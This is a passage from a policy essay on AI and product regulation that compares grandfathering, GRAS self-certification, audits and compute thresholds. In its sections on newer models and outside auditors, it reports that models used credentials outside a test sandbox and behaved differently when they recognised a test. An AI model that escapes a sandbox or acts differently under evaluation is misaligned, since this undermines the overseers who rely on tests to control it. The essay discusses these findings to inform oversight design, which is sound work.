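That exemption is also broader than it may look. According to the legislators' explanation, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a company that lawfully sold just one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling others of the same type and model without further obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the law.

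For example, on 1 December 2027 a company might sell one copy of a program that ranks job applicants. It could sell 10,000 more copies in 2030 without putting the program through the Act's conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements. A rival that made its first sale on 3 December 2027 would have to comply in full, even if its program were better. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a significant change to the design of the first company's program after the cut-off would end its exemption.

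The Omnibus made the exempt group larger. Article 111 originally set the cut-off for high-risk systems at 2 August 2026, and the amended text ties it to the postponed start of the high-risk rules. Systems that first go on sale in the additional 16 months, or 24 months for AI in regulated products, will also qualify. If one of these systems never changes significantly, the delay may become a permanent exemption.

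Fairness is a weak reason to grandfather these late arrivals. A company that sells its first unit in November 2027 will have had more than three years to read the Act. It could reply that the technical standards were late, so it knew it would have to comply but not exactly how. That would support a grace period ending some time after the standards appear, which is less than the company gets.

Whether companies will exploit the exemption depends on how long they can leave a design unchanged. A chatbot that nobody updated for five years would lose most of its customers. A credit-scoring system inside a bank might run for that long without much trouble, and its owner would then face the same choice as power plant owners under New Source Review. The owner might put off making the system fairer or more accurate, because the improvement could count as a significant change and bring the system under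 the full rules.

The two-year grace period matters less for general-purpose models. If developers replace their models every six months, a model released in July 2025 will be four generations old when the period ends in August 2027. Most users will have switched to newer models, except businesses that have built products around the old one and do not want to rebuild them.

### Newer models can be safer or more dangerous

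The power plant argument assumes that the new product is cleaner than the old one. Some AI models fit that assumption well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested several of them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain what a model does. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the older Mythos 5.

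Suppose a law had exempted Mythos 5 and held up Mythos 5.2 for a long review. On tasks like those in the test, customers who stayed with Mythos 5 would have seen this behaviour about 12 times as often as they would have with Mythos 5.2. Even if Mythos 5 handled only 7.4 percent of such tasks and Mythos 5.2 handled the rest, the older model would account for half of the incidents, much as the old power plants produced most of the sulphur dioxide.

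The true difference may be smaller than the test suggests, because Mythos 5.2 is more likely to recognise a test, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't. In separate audits, Anthropic checked the models' internal activity for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. It found strong signs in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema also criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

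Comparing Mythos 5.2 with a different model, Opus 5.5, gives the opposite result. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3 percent of scenarios, about as often as Mythos 5.2, but Mythos 5.2 is better at finding security flaws. When Anthropic tested both models on 1,829 flaws that researchers had already published, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 percent, a difference of about 150 flaws. Pogorelec quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in Mozilla's scans. Mozilla uses these results to repair Firefox, but an attacker with the same model could use them to break in.

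Such gains can arrive quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could exploit weakly secured systems. About a month after the first Mythos launch, AISI tested a newer version on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

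There are similar but weaker signs in biology. Anthropic asked expert teams to work on difficult problems with Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from the company's report. No team's plan scored above three out of ten for feasibility, so the model saved the experts time without giving them a plan that was likely to work.

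When the danger comes from a model's ability, it makes sense to examine new models more strictly than old ones, and people who keep using an old model do less harm by it. Anthropic relies on this itself. Fable 5.2, the version of the same model that the company sells to the general public, has stricter safeguards, and when they block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model answers instead.

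A model's age is therefore a poor guide to how much scrutiny it needs. Mythos 5.2 appears to behave more safely than Mythos 5 but to be more capable of helping someone do harm than Opus 5.5. A regulator could run the same tests on every model still in use, whatever its release date. Limited capacity is a weaker excuse here than it was for EPA, because there are far fewer frontier models than industrial chemicals and a developer can rerun an automated test on an old model fairly cheaply.

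Old models also need another review because evidence about them continues to emerge after release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. A law that exempted models by release date would not require anyone to reassess models already on sale when such evidence appears.

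## Self-certification: companies that judge their own products

The AI Act exempts some high-risk systems because they reached the market before a certain date, and others because the company that makes them has decided that they are not high-risk. The second exemption is an example of self-certification, in which a company's own decision that its product is safe or falls outside a stricter rule has legal effect. Similarly, when a US food company concludes that an ingredient is GRAS ("generally recognized as safe"), it can sell the ingredient without FDA approval.

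Self-certification avoids the kind of delay that kept bemotrizinol out of most American sunscreens for 21 years. A food company with a better preservative can start selling it as soon as its own experts are satisfied. But perhaps nobody without a stake in the answer will ever look at the evidence.

### Four grades of scrutiny

Laws differ in how much of the judgement they leave to the company. The table shows four levels, using a second-hand car dealer as an example.

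| Grade | Who decides | What officials know | The car's brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret self-judgement | The company | Nothing, unless they ask | The dealer checks them and tells nobody |
| Self-judgement with notice | The company | What the company concluded | The dealer files a signed statement |
| Third-party assessment | An outside assessor | What the assessor concluded | A private garage tests them |
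| Official approval | Officials | The evidence itself | A government inspector tests them before the sale |

The grade doesn't fully determine how carefully a product is checked. Officials may file a notice without reading it. A garage that gets most of its work from one dealer has a reason to pass that dealer's cars, even though it is a separate business.

### The GRAS exemption from 1958 to 2016

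In 1958 Congress required companies to get FDA's approval before using a food additive, but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) says Congress meant the exemption for common ingredients such as oil and vinegar. An ingredient can qualify through common use in food before 1958 or through scientific evidence. According to FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, the scientific route requires the same quantity and quality of evidence as an approval, and companies should ordinarily rely on published evidence. Experts must also broadly agree that the ingredient is safe, so in principle this route is harder than getting an approval. But FDA has interpreted the law as letting the manufacturer decide whether its own ingredient qualifies, and the manufacturer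 does not have to tell anyone.

FDA issued its first list of GRAS substances in 1959. GAO's *Food Safety* (2010) reports that the agency thought a complete list "impracticable". In the late 1960s, new research raised doubts about cyclamates, a group of sweeteners that FDA had considered GRAS. President Nixon ordered a review of the existing substances in 1969. A committee of outside scientists published 115 reports on more than 370 substances between 1972 and 1980, according to Pharma Excipients' *GRAS Substances (SCOGS) Database*. EPA reviewed far fewer old industrial chemicals. However, FDA's *History of the GRAS List and SCOGS Reviews* reports that the committee did not review many of the substances that companies had cleared for themselves.

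From 1972 a company could petition FDA to confirm that its ingredient was GRAS. Each petition led to a rulemaking, and FDA fell so far behind that companies stopped waiting for a decision. By the late 1980s, according to Food Safety Magazine, they often began selling an ingredient once FDA had accepted the petition for filing, and FDA typically took no further action.

In 1997 FDA proposed to replace petitions with voluntary notices. A company could send FDA its reasons for considering an ingredient GRAS, and FDA would reply that it had no questions, that the notice did not provide a sufficient basis for that conclusion, or that it had stopped evaluating the notice at the company's request. FDA ran this programme as an interim policy for 19 years, until its *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016) made it final.

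Companies sent FDA 274 notices between 1998 and 2008. FDA had no questions about 211 of them, found 16 insufficient and stopped evaluating 41. Six were still pending when GAO counted. Companies had a commercial reason to send notices, because food manufacturers prefer to buy ingredients that FDA has looked at. But a company could discuss its evidence with FDA informally, learn that it was too weak, and not file a notice. It could also keep selling an ingredient after FDA had found the notice insufficient. One international food company told GAO that it made about five GRAS determinations a year without notifying FDA.

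GAO concluded in 2010 that FDA's oversight did not help ensure the safety of all new GRAS ingredients. FDA could not estimate how many GRAS determinations companies had made without telling it, and it had not systematically re-examined GRAS substances since the 1980s. Between 2004 and 2008, individuals and consumer groups had filed 11 petitions about substances such as salt and trans fats, and FDA had decided on only one. FDA did not withdraw GRAS status from partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, until 2015. GAO's website still lists two of its six recommendations as open: that FDA should require basic information about every determination, and that it should reconsider old ones more systematically.

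FDA officials told GAO that they were not greatly concerned about the missing information, because GRAS substances generally pose little risk. That may be true of most of them, but investigators cannot easily trace an illness to an ingredient they don't know is in the food. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish. The suspected cause was tara flour, for which FDA had received no GRAS notice, and the agency later concluded that it was not GRAS. Those people fell ill soon after eating the dish, but if an ingredient slightly raised the risk of heart disease over 20 years, customer complaints would probably never reveal it.

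### Who makes the safety judgements

The best evidence on who decides that an ingredient is safe comes from the notices that companies chose to file. Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined all 451 notices from 1997 to 2012 and classified each by who had made the judgement:

| Who made the judgement | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
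| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 60 | 13.3% |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 290 | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0 | 0% |

The panels drew heavily on the same people. Of the 216 experts who served on at least one panel, ten held 43 percent of all the seats, and 225 of the 290 panels included at least one of those ten. One emeritus professor sat on 128 panels.

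NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* quotes a critic of the study, who replied that the researchers should be pleased to see such an experienced toxicologist involved. Experience is an advantage, and Neltner and colleagues accept that frequent panellists may know the criteria well. But an experienced panellist who wants more work still has a reason to avoid disappointing the companies that provide it.

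The study could not show whether this incentive changed any decision. Neltner and colleagues did not re-examine the safety evidence, and they say that a conflict of interest does not prove bias. They also had no comparable data on determinations that companies had kept to themselves. Neltner and others had earlier estimated that these covered about 1,000 additives. These undisclosed determinations could be worse, since a company with weak evidence has more reason to keep it from FDA.

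They found only one case in which FDA had asked to see a determination that a company had not sent it. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people who had drunk alcoholic drinks with added caffeine, FDA asked four manufacturers whether they had determined that this use of caffeine was GRAS. None of them had. So a company that has not sent FDA a determination may not have made one.

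FDA's 2017 draft guidance on expert panels advised companies to avoid financial conflicts, appoint a new panel for each question and keep a panel's organiser from sitting on it. In *Out of balance*, Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020. Companies had used a panel for 57 percent of them, their own employees for 30 percent and a consultant's employees for 13 percent. Seven people held 46 percent of the panel seats. None of the panels convened in the three years after the draft followed FDA's recommendations, and the researchers found no difference between panels from before and after it, which suggests that the voluntary advice did little. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2013 study and were already critical of the system, but anyone can check their counts against FDA's public inventory.

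### The rule FDA proposed in August 2026

FDA's proposed rule *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (August 2026) would end secret GRAS determinations by requiring companies to send FDA a notice for each use of an ingredient that they consider GRAS. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) lists seven exceptions, mostly for uses that FDA has already considered in another way. FDA would have up to 45 days to decide whether to file a notice and 180 days to review it, with two possible 90-day extensions, for a maximum of 405 days.

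The company could start selling the ingredient before it sent the notice and continue during the review, because FDA would require notice but not approval. If a company failed to send a notice, FDA would count that as a reason to examine the ingredient sooner.

For one year after the rule took effect, a company could make a streamlined submission for an ingredient already on sale. It would have to identify the substance, describe how the company used it and show that this use was already on the market, but it would not have to include the company's safety data. FDA would publish the submissions, so its registry would have the least information about the ingredients people already eat. Each listing would record the company's own belief that its ingredient was safe. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026) points out that a listing would not mean FDA had reviewed the ingredient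 or agreed that it was safe. FDA could ask for a full notice later.

FDA stopped evaluating 231, or 19 percent, of the 1,215 notices it had filed and resolved. The share was about 17 percent for human food and 37 percent for animal food. Under the voluntary programme, a company that could not or would not answer FDA's questions could ask the agency to stop, without regulatory consequences. The company avoided an official finding that its evidence was insufficient and could keep selling the ingredient. A stopped evaluation does not show that an ingredient is dangerous. Between 1998 and 2008, companies resubmitted 16 of the notices they had withdrawn, so some companies were probably fixing an incomplete file.

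Under the proposed rule, a company whose notice FDA stopped evaluating would not have met the notification requirement, even if FDA had stopped on its own initiative. But a company could still benefit from withdrawing its notice for an ingredient already on sale, because it could then take the streamlined route as long as it gave the earlier notice's file number. It could not take that route for the same use if it had instead waited for FDA's answer and FDA had found the evidence insufficient.

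FDA may not have the power to make GRAS notices compulsory. In 2016 it said that it lacked "express statutory authority" to do so, noting that Congress had expressly created a compulsory system for food packaging and other food-contact materials in 1997 but not for GRAS. It left open whether it had implied authority, which it now claims. Its main argument is that some substances sold as GRAS are food additives that need approval, and that it cannot find them without notices. In *Self-GRAS No More*, Arnall Golden Gregory expects a significant legal challenge.

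Supporters of self-certification can point out that most GRAS ingredients carry little risk and that a company that poisons its customers faces lawsuits and a ruined reputation. FDA long held that compulsory notices would take too many resources and that it could act against unsafe ingredients already on the market. It has not estimated how many staff the new system would need. If its reviewers received too many notices about familiar ingredients, they would have less time for doubtful ones.

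This is a good argument against requiring officials to read every safety file, but a weak one against keeping a basic list of ingredients and their uses. Companies already know what they put in food, and officials could keep the list without reviewing everything on it. FDA also cannot easily act against an unsafe ingredient if it doesn't know anyone is selling it.

Critics think the proposal is too weak. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, called it an important step but objected that companies could still sell an ingredient before sending a notice and would not have to submit safety data for ingredients already in use. CSPI (2026) also complained that FDA had no clear way to enforce the rule and might never finish it. Food Packaging Forum's *New York State passes bill requiring disclosure of food additives* cites a 2022 investigation by the Environmental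 Working Group, another campaign group, which found that industry rather than FDA had permitted almost 99 percent of the food chemicals introduced since 2000. The figure shows how little companies use the approval process, but not how many of the chemicals are harmful.

By early December 2026, neither FDA nor New York State had changed the law. FDA was taking comments on its proposal until 9 December (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). A New York bill would have required companies to give the state their safety evidence for GRAS ingredients that they had not disclosed to FDA, and the state would have published it. The bill passed the Assembly 106 to 32 and the Senate unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. In her veto message, Hochul said that the bill would cost millions of dollars and that food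 ingredients were more appropriately a federal matter (quoted in Post-Journal, 2026, *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill*). She also cited the steps the federal government was beginning to take. But FDA's proposal would not require the safety evidence for existing ingredients that the New York bill was meant to make public.

Even if FDA finishes the rule, companies will have a long time to comply. If FDA published the final version on 1 July 2027, the rule would take effect 60 days later, and companies would then have another 18 months, until the end of February 2029. That deadline would fall 19 years after GAO recommended that FDA require basic information about every determination.

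### An audit experiment in Gujarat

The GRAS studies show that the people who judged ingredients had conflicts of interest, but not that the conflicts changed their judgements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that measured the effect of such a conflict directly, in audits of factory pollution.

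Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories, over two years. They made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
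3. Independent technicians visited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the technicians.

The remaining factories kept the old system, and the researchers had technicians repeat the auditors' chimney measurements there too. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the technicians found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

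Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the false readings came from the arrangement and not from a few dishonest or incompetent people. Factories under the new system cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

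This is strong evidence that an outside auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be little better than self-certification. However, the researchers changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks or the central fund. The auditors also measured a physical quantity against a fixed limit, and another technician could repeat the measurement. But two honest toxicologists may disagree about whether a sweetener is safe, so a regulator would find it harder to tell a biased opinion from a reasonable one.

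### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act normally treats systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, as high-risk. Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
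- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
- It does only preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, decides whether the exception applies. The exception can never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses their personal data to evaluate them automatically.

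For example, a program that converts job applications to a common format performs a narrow procedural task. A program that ranks applicants is high-risk because it profiles them. A program that writes a half-page summary of each application is harder to classify. The provider might call this preparatory work, but if a busy recruiter reads only the summary, an applicant whose best qualification is missing from it may not get an interview. If the provider decides the program is not high-risk, it avoids requirements such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

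Such doubtful cases may be common. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent not to be, and could not classify the other 40 percent. The final wording and later guidance may have resolved some of these cases, but where doubt remains, the first judgment is made by the company that has the most to gain from the exception.

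The provider has to document its assessment before it sells the system, show it to a national authority on request, and register the system in the EU database. An authority that suspects a mistake can investigate and make the provider comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, which it considered a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have had to write down their assessments, but an authority could have asked for one only if it knew the system existed. FDA likewise can't ask about an ingredient it doesn't know exists. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026, partly because dropping registration would encourage providers to claim the exception when they should not. The legislators kept the requirement, and the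 amended law took effect two weeks before FDA announced that it wanted to make GRAS notices compulsory.

A provider that accepts that its system is high-risk usually still assesses the system itself. The Act calls this "conformity assessment based on internal control" and applies it to seven of the eight categories of sensitive use. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match those documents. It then signs a declaration of compliance and registers the system, without any outside body having to examine it first.

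Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception. Their providers can use internal control only if they have followed harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to do such assessments. While the standards are delayed, more of these systems could therefore get an outside assessment.

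The legislators limited third-party assessment at first because outside certifiers had little experience with AI. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to the other sensitive uses by a delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without a new one. FDA may not have a similar power to tighten GRAS.

### Frontier developers and outside auditors

Developers of frontier models also make most of the safety findings about their own products. A company usually designs the tests, runs them, decides whether the model has reached one of the company's capability thresholds and writes the report. Developers sometimes report findings that could hurt sales or bring extra safeguards. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour. But outsiders see only the published conclusions,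 so they cannot tell how many borderline cases a company decided in its own favour.

Some outsiders test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it does not depend on developers for income. METR, a non-profit that studies whether models can carry out long tasks without human help, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. These arrangements remove the financial conflict that the Gujarat researchers found damaging, but a developer can still usually decide who tests a model before release, for how long and with what access. A tester who publishes an embarrassing report may therefore worry about being left out next time.

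Laws have so far required little more than self-certification. California's 2025 law on frontier models makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. An earlier California bill would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to use independent evaluators for the most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

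Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a financial audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use a developer's confidential information to check its safety and security claims, and would judge its practices against outside standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Auditors with this access could find problems that testing the finished model can't reveal, such as unfavourable results that the company left out of its report.

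Deep access would not help much if the developer could dismiss an auditor who used it well. Following the Gujarat design, a regulator could collect a fee from each developer, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat some of their work. If five developers each paid $4 million a year, the regulator could spend $18 million on audits and $2 million on these repeat checks.

There are good objections to copying the design exactly. Few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and some of their staff have worked for the companies they would be auditing. An auditor may need months to understand a company's systems, and reassigning auditors every year would waste that knowledge. Developers also worry that auditors might leak valuable secrets or dangerous information. A regulator could deal with some of these problems by assigning auditors for three years at a time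 and having them work on the company's premises.

Back-checks would be less reliable for AI models than they were for factories in Gujarat, because a model, unlike a factory chimney, may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic has found signs that its models' awareness of being tested affects some of their choices. A second team could therefore rerun an automated test and get the same reassuring but wrong result as the first. Back-checks would still help catch testers who misreported their results.

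### Whether the GRAS lesson transfers to AI

The lesson from GRAS depends first on whether it failed. FDA lost track of what companies were adding to food, since it could not estimate how many ingredients they had cleared without telling it. There is less evidence that people were harmed. Trans fats did serious damage under GRAS status, but FDA knew about them, so they are better evidence of neglected review than of secret self-certification. Tara flour is a closer example of self-certification, but it is only one case. Nobody has measured how often self-certified ingredients turn out to be unsafe. The record supports a warning about losing oversight more than a prediction of widespread injury.

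It is also unclear how much self-certification contributed to the failure. The FDA had too few staff and a slow petition process, and it could have re-examined old ingredients more often, regardless of who first cleared them. The Gujarat experiment makes it more likely that the panels' conflicts of interest matter, but it cannot show how much, because its auditors took measurements, while the panels give opinions.

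AI rules share some of these features. Providers have a stake in the outcome when they apply Article 6(3) or assess their own high-risk systems, as do frontier developers when they report on their own models. But the AI Act requires providers to document and register their Article 6(3) decisions, which removes the secrecy that most weakened FDA's oversight. The two systems would be much more alike if national authorities never read the entries, which could easily happen because thousands of providers may register and each authority will have other work.

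There are so few frontier AI developers that officials could examine every one, which they could never do with food ingredients. But a food ingredient's GRAS ("generally recognized as safe") status is supposed to rest on published evidence that any toxicologist can read, while most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company. Outside auditors with access to that evidence therefore matter more for frontier models than for most food ingredients.

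The systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3) resemble GRAS substances more closely. There may be many of them, each may seem minor, and the harm may be hard to trace. A person who doesn't get a job interview will rarely know that a program left something out of a summary. It would take the authorities fairly little work to check whether the exception is working. If providers had registered 2,000 exempt systems, an authority could choose 100 at random and ask for the assessments. Finding 20 wrong would suggest that about 12 to 28 percent of the registered systems, or roughly 240 to 560, were misclassified. FDA could not have done this for GRAS substances because it had no complete list to sample from.

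## Fixed numbers: limits that technology overtakes

A provider can avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules by arguing that its system does only preparatory work. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument. A developer may think its general-purpose model is harmless, but if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes otherwise. But the threshold stays the same while the technology changes, so somebody has to notice when it no longer works and replace it.

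A proxy threshold is a measurable number that stands in for a risk that is hard to measure. A fairground ride might admit only children over 1.2 metres tall, because staff can measure a child at the gate but can't calculate how well the safety bar would hold her. The limit may be too low from the start because the operator misjudged the bar, which a better test would show. It may also become wrong later if the operator fits a different bar, even though children are the same size.

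US limits on chemicals in workplace air went out of date mainly because researchers learned more about the chemicals, while US limits on computer exports did so because computers improved. Officials have left most of the workplace limits unchanged for more than 50 years, but they repeatedly raised the export limits.

### Workplace exposure limits since 1971

When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without the usual rulemaking. In 1971 OSHA used this power to set about 400 permissible exposure limits. Each limit is the maximum concentration of a substance allowed in the air workers breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. Most of the limits came from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. OSHA could adopt these limits in bulk, but it would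 have to justify any new ones.

The hygienists kept revising their list, and in January 1989 OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule for 428 substances. It tightened 212 limits, added 164 for substances that had none, and left 52 unchanged. Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, both sued, the former because they thought some of the new limits were too strict and the latter because it thought others were too lax.

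In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the whole rule. The judges allowed OSHA to deal with many substances at once, but only if it showed for each one that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the affected industries could meet the new limit. OSHA had grouped the substances by the type of harm they cause and had relied largely on general arguments. The old limits returned in 1993, as these examples show, in parts per million:

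| Substance | 1971 limit | 1989 limit | Limit since 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Toluene, a paint solvent | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| n-Hexane, a solvent that can damage nerves | 500 | 50 | 500 |

An American employer can therefore still legally expose workers to ten times as much n-hexane as OSHA thought acceptable in 1989. OSHA has set or changed limits for about 30 substances since 1971. GAO calculated in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. At that speed, OSHA would need about 150 years to tighten the 212 limits again, even if it worked on ten substances at a time.

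OSHA acknowledges that many of its limits are outdated and inadequate, and publishes stricter recommended limits next to them. This is a clear case of ossification, because the agency wants changes it cannot get adopted.

### Export limits on computers

During the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of fast computers because buyers could use them to design weapons or break codes. In the 1990s officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1994 they raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. In 1995 President Clinton announced a new system that grouped countries by risk. Companies needed a licence to sell machines above a certain speed to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India, and the government soon had to raise that limit:

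| Change announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export-control limit on computer speed rose 27-fold in a little over six years as ordinary machines kept catching up with it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under the controls.

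GAO reported in December 2000 that the system was ineffective even with higher limits, because a buyer could link several slower, unrestricted machines to do the work of a restricted one. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure. In 2006 the government replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", which counts floating-point operations and weights them by processor type. The new limit began at 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second) and had reached 29 by the end of 2018.

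The government could change the export limits much more easily than OSHA could change its limits. Export rules are exempt from most of the usual rulemaking procedures, and no court required separate proof for each kind of computer. In 1997 Congress imposed a 180-day wait before some increases could take effect, but it cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

Officials also face different pressures over the two sets of limits. Computer makers lost sales when an export limit was too low, and they complained at once. When a workplace limit is too high, the employer saves money on ventilation, and a worker may not know that a solvent caused the numbness in their fingers. Companies have more reason to seek looser rules than tighter ones, so frequent changes don't prove that a number is right. GAO complained more than once that the government had raised the export limits without properly analysing what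 buyers could do with the faster machines.

### The numbers in AI law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York used 10^26 again in their laws on frontier models.

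The EU's main threshold is ten times lower. According to the European Commission, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as posing "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

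The threshold of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier when the EU's negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released that March. The threshold therefore covered GPT-4 and very few other models.

Training compute is in some respects a more reliable number than a laboratory measurement, because training a large model takes expensive hardware and the owner knows how long that hardware ran. But officials mostly depend on the developer to report the total. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check it.

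Outsiders can often make only a rough estimate of how much computation went into training a model. Epoch AI's estimates from models' test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, so outsiders can't tell whether that model passed the American threshold of 10^26.

### More models cross the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes developers trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have reached that level. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Many are far from the frontier. The same presumption applies to Mistral Large, which Mistral trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and to Grok-3, for which xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26, some 42 times as much.

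AI models are also starting to exceed the American figure. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines trends in spending, hardware and the number of models to forecast how many more notable models will pass that figure. Notable models are those that are, for example, highly cited, widely used or state of the art.

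| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest training run levels off, and only one or two developers continue at that scale. Even then, the count grows sixfold in three years. The forecast leaves out less notable models and counts a base model and its later variants as one, so a regulator that counts variants separately would have more models to oversee.

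*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI paper, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A rule meant for a few exceptional models would by then cover much of the industry.

### Capable models fall below it

Large training runs are getting larger, and developers are also learning to do more with the same compute through better algorithms and training data. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly two-thirds a year.

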